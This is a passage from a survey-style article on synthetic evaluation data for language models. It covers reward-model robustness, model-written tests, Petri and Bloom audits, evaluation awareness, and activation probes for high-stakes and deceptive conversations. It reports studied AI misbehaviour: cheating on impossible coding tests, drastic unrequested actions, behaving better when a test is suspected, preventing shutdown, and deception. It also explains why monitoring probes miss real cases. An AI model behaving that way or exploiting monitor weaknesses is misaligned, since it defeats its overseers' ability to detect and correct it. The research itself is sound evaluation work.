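In another test, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. These failures are convincing even though the test used only one stock phrase for doubt, but a reward model that passed might still penalise other ways of expressing it. The researchers also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had got right. The five models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

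*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. It changed 4,687 chains of reasoning without affecting their correctness, for example by adding steps. Two models were most sensitive to added steps and two to the position of a step. The most accurate model on unchanged solutions was not necessarily the most robust.

All these tests start from a fault that the researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from 50 pairs of answers that a reward model has scored, proposes reasons for the scores and tests those reasons with rewritten answers. It identified six possible biases. A bias towards conventional answers would be hard to find this way if all the answers in the pairs were conventional.

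Testers can also check whether style alone reveals the right answer. For the generated answers in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), classifiers that used only stylistic measurements were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Style therefore can't explain a very high score on this benchmark, though it could help a little.

### When chatbot answers are the right test

If a reward model will only score a chatbot's answers, conventional generated answers may be close to its target distribution. The students' mathematics would matter much less for training a chatbot than for a tutoring system.

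But training moves the chatbot's answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on standard benchmarks by training the same chatbot with each. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on other tests one version of the chatbot kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. This could be because training led to answers that the benchmarks didn't cover, although *R-Align* emphasises reward models that reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

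Searching for answers that the reward model misjudges is closer to what happens in training, just as ReQueST's high-reward queries were closer to what its agent would try. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and searches for up to 15 rounds for a paraphrase that reverses the ranking. Like the selected pictures in ImageNet-D, the paraphrases it finds show that errors exist, but their number doesn't show how often a chatbot would encounter them in training.

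## Test questions written by language models

Language models also write whole tests for other language models. Reading tests are useful for comparing model-written questions with human-written ones, because both can be about the same passages. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests that people had written about Wikipedia passages.

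The first, CondaQA, tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies. Suppose a passage reports that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. CondaQA repeats the question with three edited versions of the passage. A *paraphrase edit* words the negation differently, a *scope edit* changes what the negation applies to (now only the car survives), and an *affirmative edit* removes the negation. A model that relies on a superficial cue will probably get at least one of the four versions wrong.

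Questions in DROP require arithmetic, counting or sorting with facts from a passage. One passage lists prices of Basquiat paintings, and the question is how much more one sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. A *compositional edit* adds a step to the question, such as comparing the 2016 price with the 2007 and 2008 prices combined.

### Getting valid questions

One of the researchers checked 16 GPT-4 Turbo questions from each promising prompt against the original guidelines. Only three were valid when the prompt contained the full instructions that CondaQA's human writers had received. The model did better when it wrote eight questions for each passage and further model calls filtered out unsuitable ones, such as questions unrelated to the negation. In larger samples written with the best prompts, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. The same prompts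 had reached 81% and 100% on the samples of 16, but those figures were too high because the prompts had been chosen by their results on so few questions.

Gill and colleagues showed generated and human-written questions side by side to 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing. The participants judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, they judged 81.2% of the generated questions and 78.1% of the human-written ones valid. When asked which question or edit better met the guidelines, they chose the generated one somewhat more often in most categories, but preferred the human-written compositional edits for DROP.

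Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated edits were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally, whereas human writers sometimes interpreted them loosely or added flair. If so, checking validity could favour the easier of two tests.

### Scores on the two versions

To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated questions that one of them judged valid and that at least two of three crowdworkers answered the same way. They then tested five models on both versions. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

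| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On average, the generated versions raised scores by 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 points on DROP.

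The DROP figure probably overstates the difference. The human-written sample contained only questions for which someone had also written a compositional edit, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. Gill and colleagues ruled out a fault in their scoring but couldn't fully explain why the sample was so hard.

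DROP's original writers also had to write questions that an older reading model, BiDAF, could not answer, a requirement that GPT-4 Turbo did not have. Selecting items that a model gets wrong makes a test harder, as it did in ImageNet-D.

The CondaQA difference is smaller but more trustworthy, because o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the human-written sample as on the larger set it came from. The agreement filter may still have contributed to the difference, since it may have removed some generated questions that were difficult rather than ambiguous. The human-written questions didn't go through the filter because they already had answers.

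The generated version wasn't easier by every measure. A stricter score counts a CondaQA question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of the passage. The average on this score rose only from 41.9% to 44.1%, and Llama's score fell from 51.2% to 36.4%.

### Questions that give too much away

The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, and the human-written ones averaged 27. One of the longer human-written questions asks whether a composer's estate would be earning noticeable royalties today if he had been able and willing to copyright a song. Answering it requires reasoning about a hypothetical, which a short question about the same negated statement might not require.

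In other tests, though, the generated questions are longer than the human ones, and the extra length makes them easier. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a program that splits a document into sections and has a language model list topics in each one. For every topic, the model writes a question, the correct answer and an explanation of the answer. The models under test then answer the questions without seeing the document.

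A test question written by a language model must include enough context to make sense on its own, but some generators included far too much. The more tokens a generator used per question, the more its test tended to overstate models' accuracy compared with human-written questions. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the questions from GPT-4.1-mini.

Even a question that Majurski and Matuszek present as high quality contains most of its own answer. It asks why a pion, a particle exchanged between a proton and a neutron, can transmit the strong nuclear force without being directly observable, but it also mentions the pion's "fleeting existence" and includes the formula of the uncertainty principle.

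Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the extra detail puts the model being tested in the right "state of mind". The detail could instead just rule out wrong answers, especially in a multiple-choice test. Either way, a reviewer who checks that questions are clear and correct would probably approve of it.

### Asking for varied and difficult questions

Asking for harder questions might solve these problems. Yuan, Feng and colleagues tried this in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025). They described the subject matter of three human-written tests to GPT-4o mini and asked it for multiple-choice questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10. The tests were MATH, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense).

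They measured a question's actual difficulty by how many of 12 language models got it wrong. The correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.11 for MATH, 0.05 for HellaSwag and 0.02 for MMLU-Pro, so asking for a hard question made almost no difference. When GPT-4o mini rated the difficulty of its finished MMLU-Pro questions, the correlation was 0.09. Having the model answer each question several times worked much better, as the correlation between how often its answers differed from the answer key and actual difficulty was 0.42. GPT-4o showed a similar weakness with programming problems. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025), it was asked to write 385 "Hard" problems and then labelled 384 of them "Medium".

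The results on variety are more mixed. The generated questions were less varied in wording than the human-written ones in all three subjects, but clearly less varied in meaning only for MATH. Yuan and colleagues also measured whether questions test different skills, by checking whether the same models tend to fail them. By this measure, the generated questions were more varied in every subject. Adding randomly chosen attributes to the prompts made the wording of the MATH questions more varied but hardly changed the variety of skills.

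Yuan and colleagues combined several improvements in a system called BenchMaker. It checks its answers at each step, measures difficulty from repeated attempts, and gives the generator its hardest questions so far as examples to surpass. On MATH, the 12 models got 77% of BenchMaker's hardest questions wrong, about the same as for the hardest human-written ones (75%). Simple prompting had produced an error rate of 64%, but some of that came from faulty answer keys. At one stage of development, better answer checking lowered the error rate on the hardest questions from 63% to 52%, because models were no longer marked wrong for correct answers. A manual check of 80 questions from the finished system found six with a wrong key or no correct option.

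### Level and ranking

A company that needs a model to answer at least 80% of its customers' questions correctly must get the *level* of the score right. If it only wants the better of two models, it needs the right *ranking*. A generated test can fail at one and succeed at the other. Write Hᵢ for model i's score on a human-written test and Gᵢ for its score on the generated version:

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + c + dᵢ.

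Here c is the average change across all models, and dᵢ is how much model i's change differs from that average. As with CoSy's comparison of labelling methods, c doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking changes only if the dᵢ differ enough for one model to overtake another.

For CondaQA, c is 6.8 points, while dᵢ is +7.5 for GPT-4o and −6.4 for Llama. GPT-4o therefore moved from last place to first, and Llama from first to third. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But the generated version had at most 59 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points, and chance could explain much of the reordering. On DROP, c is three times as large, yet the order of the five models didn't change.

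*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) also found that generated data predicted models' rankings better than their scores. The researchers had six language models generate test examples for several tasks and then solve them. One task was to identify what a customer making a flight enquiry wants. Averaged over the six generators, the root-mean-square difference between scores on generated and real enquiries was about 24 percentage points, but the rank correlation was 0.94. Rankings were less reliable for the task of finding names in political texts, where the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.94 depending on how the researchers scored partly correct answers.

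The 12 models' scores on BenchMaker's questions had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.85 for questions from simple prompting. For MATH, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.69. These are Pearson correlations, which stay the same if every score rises by the same amount, so they don't show that the models scored as high on the generated questions as on the original benchmarks.

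Majurski and Matuszek combined questions from five generators and obtained a rank correlation of 0.91 with human-written multiple-choice questions, but only 0.61 with open-ended ones. When they generated questions from textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.83.

These high correlations call for caution for two reasons. First, Majurski and Matuszek had Llama 4 Maverick rewrite most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage. It also wrote the wrong options, so the "human" test was partly generated too. Using other models for the rewriting made little difference. Second, the 13 models they ranked varied widely, from very small ones to GPT-4.1. A test can put such different models in roughly the right order and still be useless for choosing between two close competitors, which is often the choice a buyer faces.

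### Whether a generator's relatives have an advantage

The generator and closely related models have a *self-advantage* if their dᵢ is positive. The results from Gill and colleagues show little sign of one. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, but its score rose by 3.0 points on CondaQA, less than half the average gain, and by 22.5 points on DROP, slightly above the average. The other two OpenAI models gained the most on CondaQA, but Llama gained the most on DROP.

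Maheshwari and colleagues measured self-advantage by comparing a model's lead over the six-model average on its own data with its lead on data from the other models. The average advantage was 6.1 percentage points for the smaller Mixtral model and 1.6 for the larger one. They conclude that smaller models favour their own data while larger ones show little or no bias. Their other results support this only weakly. GPT-4o had a larger advantage than the smaller GPT-4o mini (3.3 and 1.9 points), and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data. The smaller Mixtral's average also depends heavily on one task, comparing the meaning of tweets, where its advantage was 22.3 points. Self-advantage therefore appears to have been small in most cases and to have varied by task.

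*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from a search competition with 51 queries written by people and 31 generated by language models. Search systems of all types tended to score higher on the generated queries. Systems that used GPT models seemed to benefit most, although the overall ranking of systems remained fairly similar.

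Part of that benefit came from the grading. When GPT-4 judged which documents were relevant, it gave higher scores than people did, and on one of two measures it favoured GPT-based systems slightly. The statistical model estimated how much GPT-based systems gained from having GPT-4 judge the documents, but not from having it write the queries, so the evidence that the queries alone gave them an advantage is weaker.

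Wrong answer keys could also create a self-advantage. Yuan and colleagues argue that such errors don't affect rankings if all models score equally well on the faulty questions. In that case, if a share K of the questions is faulty, the difference between two models is multiplied by 1 − K. But a key is often wrong because the generator has learned something false, and a related model may have learned it too. Suppose 7.5% of the keys are wrong, and a related model's answers match 60% of them while an unrelated model's match 20%. The related model then gains 0.075 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 3 percentage points over the unrelated one.

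A model's advantage on questions it wrote can only be corrected by comparing generators, but the familiarity of generated text may help models from every developer. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) found that methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data often misclassified generated text as training data, even when a different model had written it.

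### Asking models about their own dispositions

Answer keys are harder to check for questions about a model's own dispositions than for a reading test, which has correct answers. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced a widely used set of questions about dispositions. The part about risks from advanced AI has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as desire for power, desire for survival and awareness of being an AI. People wrote about a third of these questions and a language model wrote the rest, and crowdworkers checked a sample.

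One test question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. The model can answer that human input is crucial, or that it would like to start doing so today. The score is the share of answers that match the behaviour being tested, here a desire for power.

In 2024, researchers gave the human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The answers differed significantly in 14 of the 16 categories. On average, the scores were 14 percentage points apart for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The largest gap was in the power-seeking category, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

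The significance test compared four runs of the same questions, so it didn't account for chance variation in which questions the writers produced. But a typical category has hundreds of questions, so this variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Errors in the questions may explain some of these differences. Some model-written questions hinted at which option to choose, contained no actual question or appeared more than ten times. Some categories, including power-seeking, also had reversed answer keys. If the power-seeking key was still reversed when the 88% was calculated, the correct figure would be 12%, and Haiku would look slightly less power-seeking on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones.

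The researchers then generated new questions with a newer model, reusing the original category definitions and examples and adding topics extracted from the human-written questions. The gap fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after they added the topics, so much of the original difference probably came from what the questions were about. A simple classifier could tell the two original sets apart with 99% accuracy, but this fell to 70% after regeneration.

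### Why the gap does not show inflated safety

These results show that two tests with the same name can measure different things. To tell whether generated questions make models look safer, researchers would still need to know how the models behave in the situations the test is supposed to represent.

The human-written questions can't fill this role because they are not a sample of real situations, and crowdworkers may have had only a few ideas about what power-seeking looks like. A language model graded both sets for quality, giving the human-written questions an average of 7.2 out of 10 and the original model-written ones 8.1. Such a grader may be biased towards generated text, but the researchers also found faults in both sets when they read them. They left the human topics out of their final questions because those topics didn't cover everything of interest.

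Closing the gap therefore meant that the generator had successfully imitated the questions people wrote. If people had asked only about running for president and editing holy books, a generator that copied these topics would produce matching scores and leave the same situations untested.

The differences also don't necessarily make the tested model look better. The model-written power-seeking questions made Haiku look much more dangerous, if the results are taken literally. A model's choice between two short statements may also be weak evidence of what it would do with access to a company's servers, whoever wrote the statements.

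### From questions to whole scenarios

Newer tools put models into situations where they can act. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that uses one language model, the *auditor*, to test another. In a multi-turn conversation, the auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. Other models then score the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user. Anthropic had already used auditing agents to assess its own models, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

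Each Petri conversation starts from a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation for the auditor to create. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new ones include models colluding with each other and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. The developers drew on real incidents, safety research, and situations that may arise only with future models. People thus provide the variety of situations, and the auditor fills in the details. This should cover a wider range than asking a model for 181 dangerous situations, but the number of seeds doesn't show how much of real use they represent.

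*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes one behaviour chosen by a researcher, generates many scenarios in which it could occur, and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The tool's scores correlated strongly with the developers' labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

These checks support Bloom's scoring, but they don't show that its scenarios cover the situations where the behaviour occurs in practice, since a narrow set of scenarios could separate the same models. A rate of 10% in Bloom means that the behaviour occurred in 10% of the generated scenarios, and the rate in use could be much higher or lower. Anthropic makes a similar point about Petri's scores, which depend on how many seeds could plausibly trigger a behaviour. It calls that number "largely arbitrary" and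 recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also recognise that a generated scenario is artificial and behave better because of it. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Reading tests mostly avoid this problem.

A model's ability to recognise generated tasks as tests is a separate problem from low coverage. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of coding tasks it believes are real but only 2% of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in half of the generated tasks, the measured rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. Adding a wider range of tasks doesn't help if they are just as easy to recognise. 1,000 perfectly realistic versions of one task would give the correct 10% for that task but no information about any other.

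Lack of variety can make a test easier to recognise. Among other changes, Petri 2.0 gave the auditor more specific and varied names and places, made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and removed wording that implied nobody was watching. It also added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the model sees them. Together, these changes and the classifier reduced the rate at which Claude models said they suspected a test by a median of 47.3%. The rate of unstated suspicion may have changed by a different amount.

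After the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The developers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more mundane details. A lower rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model no longer noticed the opportunity.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how recognisable tests are without relying on what the tested model says. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked it to identify the test. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly in 4.6% of cases with ordinary Petri transcripts of coding tasks, and in 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

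The tasks included a test that no honest solution could pass and an instruction not to change that test. More realistic versions of the tasks did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This may mean that recognising an evaluation has little effect on cheating, or that the improved versions were still too easy to recognise. Recognition is also easier in the comparison than for the model under test, which sees a single conversation without a real one beside it.

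Making individual messages more realistic may not be enough to make some kinds of conversation realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to give the auditor more realistic user messages. The messages became harder to distinguish from real ones, but the full conversations did not. The main obstacles seemed to be the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations developed over several turns.

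Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also describes an add-on called Dish that can run a test inside the software used with the model in real deployments, including the actual system prompt. This removes many artificial details, but an unusual situation can still suggest to the model that it is being tested.

Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. The judge, which had to tell tests from real use, almost never mistook the scenario for real use, even when it included real prompts and code. A more detailed and realistic seed raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and code raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests if they contained harmful requests. A developer who discards every scenario that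 looks like a test will therefore tend to discard high-stakes scenarios, including some that could really happen.

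## Training and testing activation probes on synthetic conversations

Once people are using a model, its developer may want to know which conversations need a closer look. A second language model could read them all, but that takes a lot of compute. An *activation probe* can monitor them with much less, because it is a small classifier that works on numbers the first model already computes while processing a conversation. (Activation probes are unrelated to the probe inputs of earlier sections.) Developers usually train activation probes on conversations written by a language model, and sometimes test them on such conversations too.

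### How a probe learns to detect high stakes

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one layer's list by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score. It then combines the token scores s₁, …, sₙ into one score for the conversation, for example with the weighted average

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ).

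Researchers choose in advance what a probe should detect, whereas they have to work out the meaning of a sparse autoencoder's feature afterwards. Training adjusts the probe's weights until labelled examples of the chosen property score higher than the counterexamples. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, their plain average is 1, but an average weighted towards high scores is about 2.7, so a single high-scoring token can decide the result.

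McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. Labelled examples are scarce, so they used GPT-4o to write the training data. When they asked for examples directly, GPT-4o relied too much on a few telltale words, so they had it first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a class discovering that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and the low-stakes one is pupils losing interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a similar message for each situation, varying the tone, length, language and style as requested.

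It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages with ratings from 4 to 7, uncertain ratings, or words that gave the answer away, which left 8,000 messages. Some clues remained, and the finished probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

### What a held-out split cannot reveal

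The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on generated messages held out of training, and averaged about 0.916 on six outside datasets. This means they scored a low-stakes conversation above a high-stakes one in about 8% of pairs on the outside datasets, compared with under 1% on the generated messages.

Keeping some data out of training, in a *held-out split*, shows whether a classifier has merely memorised its examples. But if a developer generates all the conversations first and then divides them at random, both parts contain the same kinds of conversation. Write qₖ for the share of kind k in the generated set and aₖ for the probe's accuracy on that kind. The held-out split then estimates

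q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … .

If the generator never writes kind k, qₖ is zero, and aₖ can take any value without changing the result.

Suppose that 30% of the high-stakes conversations a deployed probe will monitor involve an AI agent calling software tools, and that the synthetic data contains none of these. If the probe detects 98% of the other kinds, its detection rate on held-out synthetic data will be 98%. Its detection rate in deployment could be anywhere from about 69%, if it detects none of the tool-calling conversations, to about 99%, if it detects all of them.

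The conversations that McKenzie and colleagues generated lacked tool calls and multi-turn exchanges, which both occur in the outside datasets. Their held-out messages had word frequencies close to those of the training data, with a KL divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.82 to 2.50 for the outside datasets. Even the scores on the outside datasets may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o labelled those datasets too and the researchers again removed ambiguous conversations, which a deployed monitor can't skip.

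The problem also affects the choice between classifiers. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes image classifiers that researchers deliberately trained on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. A developer who compared models only on synthetic pictures would not notice that these classifiers perform poorly on real ones. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier, but the example shows that good results on synthetic data don't rule one out.

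Real data can have the same fault if the training and test splits come from the same few datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts in one public dataset from harmless ones in another. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two unfamiliar datasets of malicious prompts, the probes correctly classified between 0% and 43%.

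The probes seem to have learned typical phrasing and vocabulary. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the held-out prompts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread, the probes still classed most of the prompts as malicious. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The language models themselves were at least 96% accurate when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, so they could make a distinction that the probes had failed to use.

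### When more conversations stop helping

If a probe does badly on real conversations, a developer might try generating more training data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured when this stops helping. The study trained probes for three concepts:

- *High-stakes*: the situation could have serious consequences.
- *Harmful*: the assistant's reply could harm a person.
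- *Instruction*: the reply does what the user asked.

The evaluation used 6,462 conversations from 14 distributions, with four for each of the first two concepts and six for the third. Each instruction distribution represents one way of failing, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question again.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt gave them only the concept and an example, while a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations. The *saturation point* is the training size after which no further doubling raises the AUROC by more than 0.01. The table gives saturation points for the detailed prompt, and AUROCs at 590 conversations averaged over the four language models. The last column is for probes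 trained on conversations from the evaluation distributions.

| Concept | Saturation point | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 110–170 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 110–350 | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction | 350 to over 590 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The probes for harmful replies levelled off well below the performance the same type of probe could reach. A flat learning curve therefore shows that more conversations from the same generator and prompt won't help much, but it doesn't show that those conversations cover the inputs the probe will be used on. More data can even make a probe less accurate. With the general prompt and Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the instruction probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590.

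### Does one kind of conversation prepare a probe for another?

Instruction probes might need more data simply because their evaluation contains six kinds of conversation, while the other probes' evaluations contain four. To check this, Checkervarty trained probes on three sets for each target kind: only that kind, the full mixture, and the mixture without that kind. The study compared them by *half-gain size*, the number of training conversations that produces half the total improvement.

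If training a probe on one of six kinds of conversation doesn't help it with the others, only one in six conversations in an even mixture helps with the target kind. The mixture then needs to be six times as large as a set of the target kind alone to be as useful for training. If the kinds are interchangeable, the two sets can be the same size.

With only the target kind, the median half-gain size was 11 generated conversations for instruction and 7 each for harmful and high-stakes, so the probes learned a single kind about equally quickly for all three concepts. With the mixture, it was 117 for instruction, 18 for harmful and 8 for high-stakes. When Checkervarty removed the target kind, the remaining conversations still gave 95% of the improvement for high-stakes and 90% for harmful, but only 67% for instruction. The concepts therefore need different amounts of data mostly because of *coverage*,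 in this case how well some kinds of conversation substitute for others.

This makes sense for the instruction concept, because an unjustified refusal is usually easy to recognise, but recognising one doesn't help much in noticing that a summary exaggerates its source. A probe trained on real refusals performed close to chance on the other five ways of failing.

### Transfer on generated and real conversations

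A simpler form of the test trains a probe on one kind of conversation and scores it on the others. The resulting *transfer AUROC* was consistently higher when both kinds were generated than when both came from existing datasets:

| Concept | Generated conversations | Real conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

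The order of the concepts is the same in both columns, so generated conversations correctly showed where transfer was weakest. But they made it look much better than it was. For instruction, the share of wrongly ordered pairs was 20% on generated conversations and 41% on real ones, where guessing would give 50%. ("Real" is a loose term here, since some of the existing datasets include templated refusals or text that language models rewrote.)

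The difference could come from the training conversations or the test conversations. Checkervarty also used the evaluation data to test the probes trained on generated conversations, and their transfer AUROCs were 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66, in the order of the table. The probes were the same, so the drop of 0.13 to 0.18 must come from the test conversations. This also means the small size of the real training sets can't be the main explanation. Those sets had only 66 to 68 conversations for each way of failing an instruction, which may have lowered the 0.59 somewhat. But the real high-stakes sets also gave a lower score, even though they had 274 or more conversations of each kind, compared with roughly 150 in a generated set.

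Cleaner labels are another possible reason, because a generator writes each conversation to fit its label. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A appears as

A(1 − 2e) + e.

If a fraction e of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 1 − e. Probes trained on the evaluation distributions averaged about 0.98, so random errors probably affect no more than about 2% of labels. Errors at that rate would lower an AUROC of 0.80 only to 0.79.

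Differences in labelling rules between datasets are harder to rule out. In one harmful-reply dataset, a language model used to check the labels flagged some because they fitted the user's request rather than the assistant's reply. A probe can learn such a rule and do well on that dataset, but the rule won't help on a dataset labelled differently. The generators worked from one definition of each concept, so their labels were probably more consistent across kinds of conversation.

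The real and generated datasets also differ in design. Most of the real harmful and instruction datasets pair one user message with a good and a bad reply, so the topic doesn't predict the label. The generators wrote the two classes in separate requests, so a probe may have learned differences in topic or style. This difference in design can't explain the high-stakes gap, because the real high-stakes conversations aren't paired this way.

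The remaining explanation is that a generator expresses a concept in much the same obvious way in every kind of conversation. This fits the findings on generated pictures and text in earlier sections, but the study doesn't isolate it. Scoring each probe on conversations from a different generator would show how much its score depends on the way one model writes.

The inflated scores matter when a developer uses them to plan. Checkervarty suggests multiplying the number of conversations needed for one kind by

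1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds and T the transfer AUROC. For instruction, this gives 3.0 with generated conversations and 5.1 with real ones. A developer with only generated data would multiply the half-gain size of 11 by 3 and expect about 33, but the measured median was 117. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for 12 of 14 real distributions, but for only 8 of 13 generated ones.

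Developers without any real conversations may also do worse than these experiments suggest. Checkervarty used a small set of real conversations to decide when to stop training the probes, even when all the training examples were generated.

### Near-perfect scores on synthetic deception

The contrast is larger for probes that detect deception, although the evidence is less controlled. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by giving the model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive. Each probe learned to tell which instruction had preceded the statement. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion and forgery. They built a synthetic test set for each type by prompting a model either to deceive in that way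 or not to.

| Test data | Probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic evasion | Trained for evasion | 0.999 |
| Synthetic hoaxes | Trained for hoaxes | 0.993 |
| Synthetic forgery | Trained for forgery | 0.989 |
| Ten other datasets | General deception probe | 0.689 on average |
| Ten other datasets | Best specialised probe for each | 0.797 on average |

The first three rows show some of the best of 16 results. Many other probes also scored highly on those three test sets, so the deception in them was probably easy to detect. The tests also resembled the training data, since both used explicit instructions to deceive, though in different words. The ten other datasets contain other forms of deception, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using generated tests. Even the 0.797 figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the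 results.

On one of the ten datasets, the general probe scored 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as *more* deceptive than dishonest ones. In an example from the paper, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gives a truthful answer to an awkward question, and the probe flags it as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model departs from what its role calls for.

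Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This suggests that the activations contain the information needed to detect the deception. However, these scores also come from held-out splits of a single source, so the probes may have relied partly on quirks of each dataset. The same doubt applies to the last column of Checkervarty's saturation table.

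*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides better evidence that a general signal exists. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.706 on a dataset about reporting insider trading and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Yoo and Skapars then limited the probe to a small number of *principal components*, the main directions in which the activations vary. Trained on the same role-playing data, the restricted probe scored about 0.22 higher on both datasets. They chose the components using labelled examples from the new datasets, but trained the probe's weights only on role-playing. The probe must therefore have learned something that also applies to the new datasets, which the unrestricted probe had mixed with details of the role-playing scenarios.

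### Choosing what to generate

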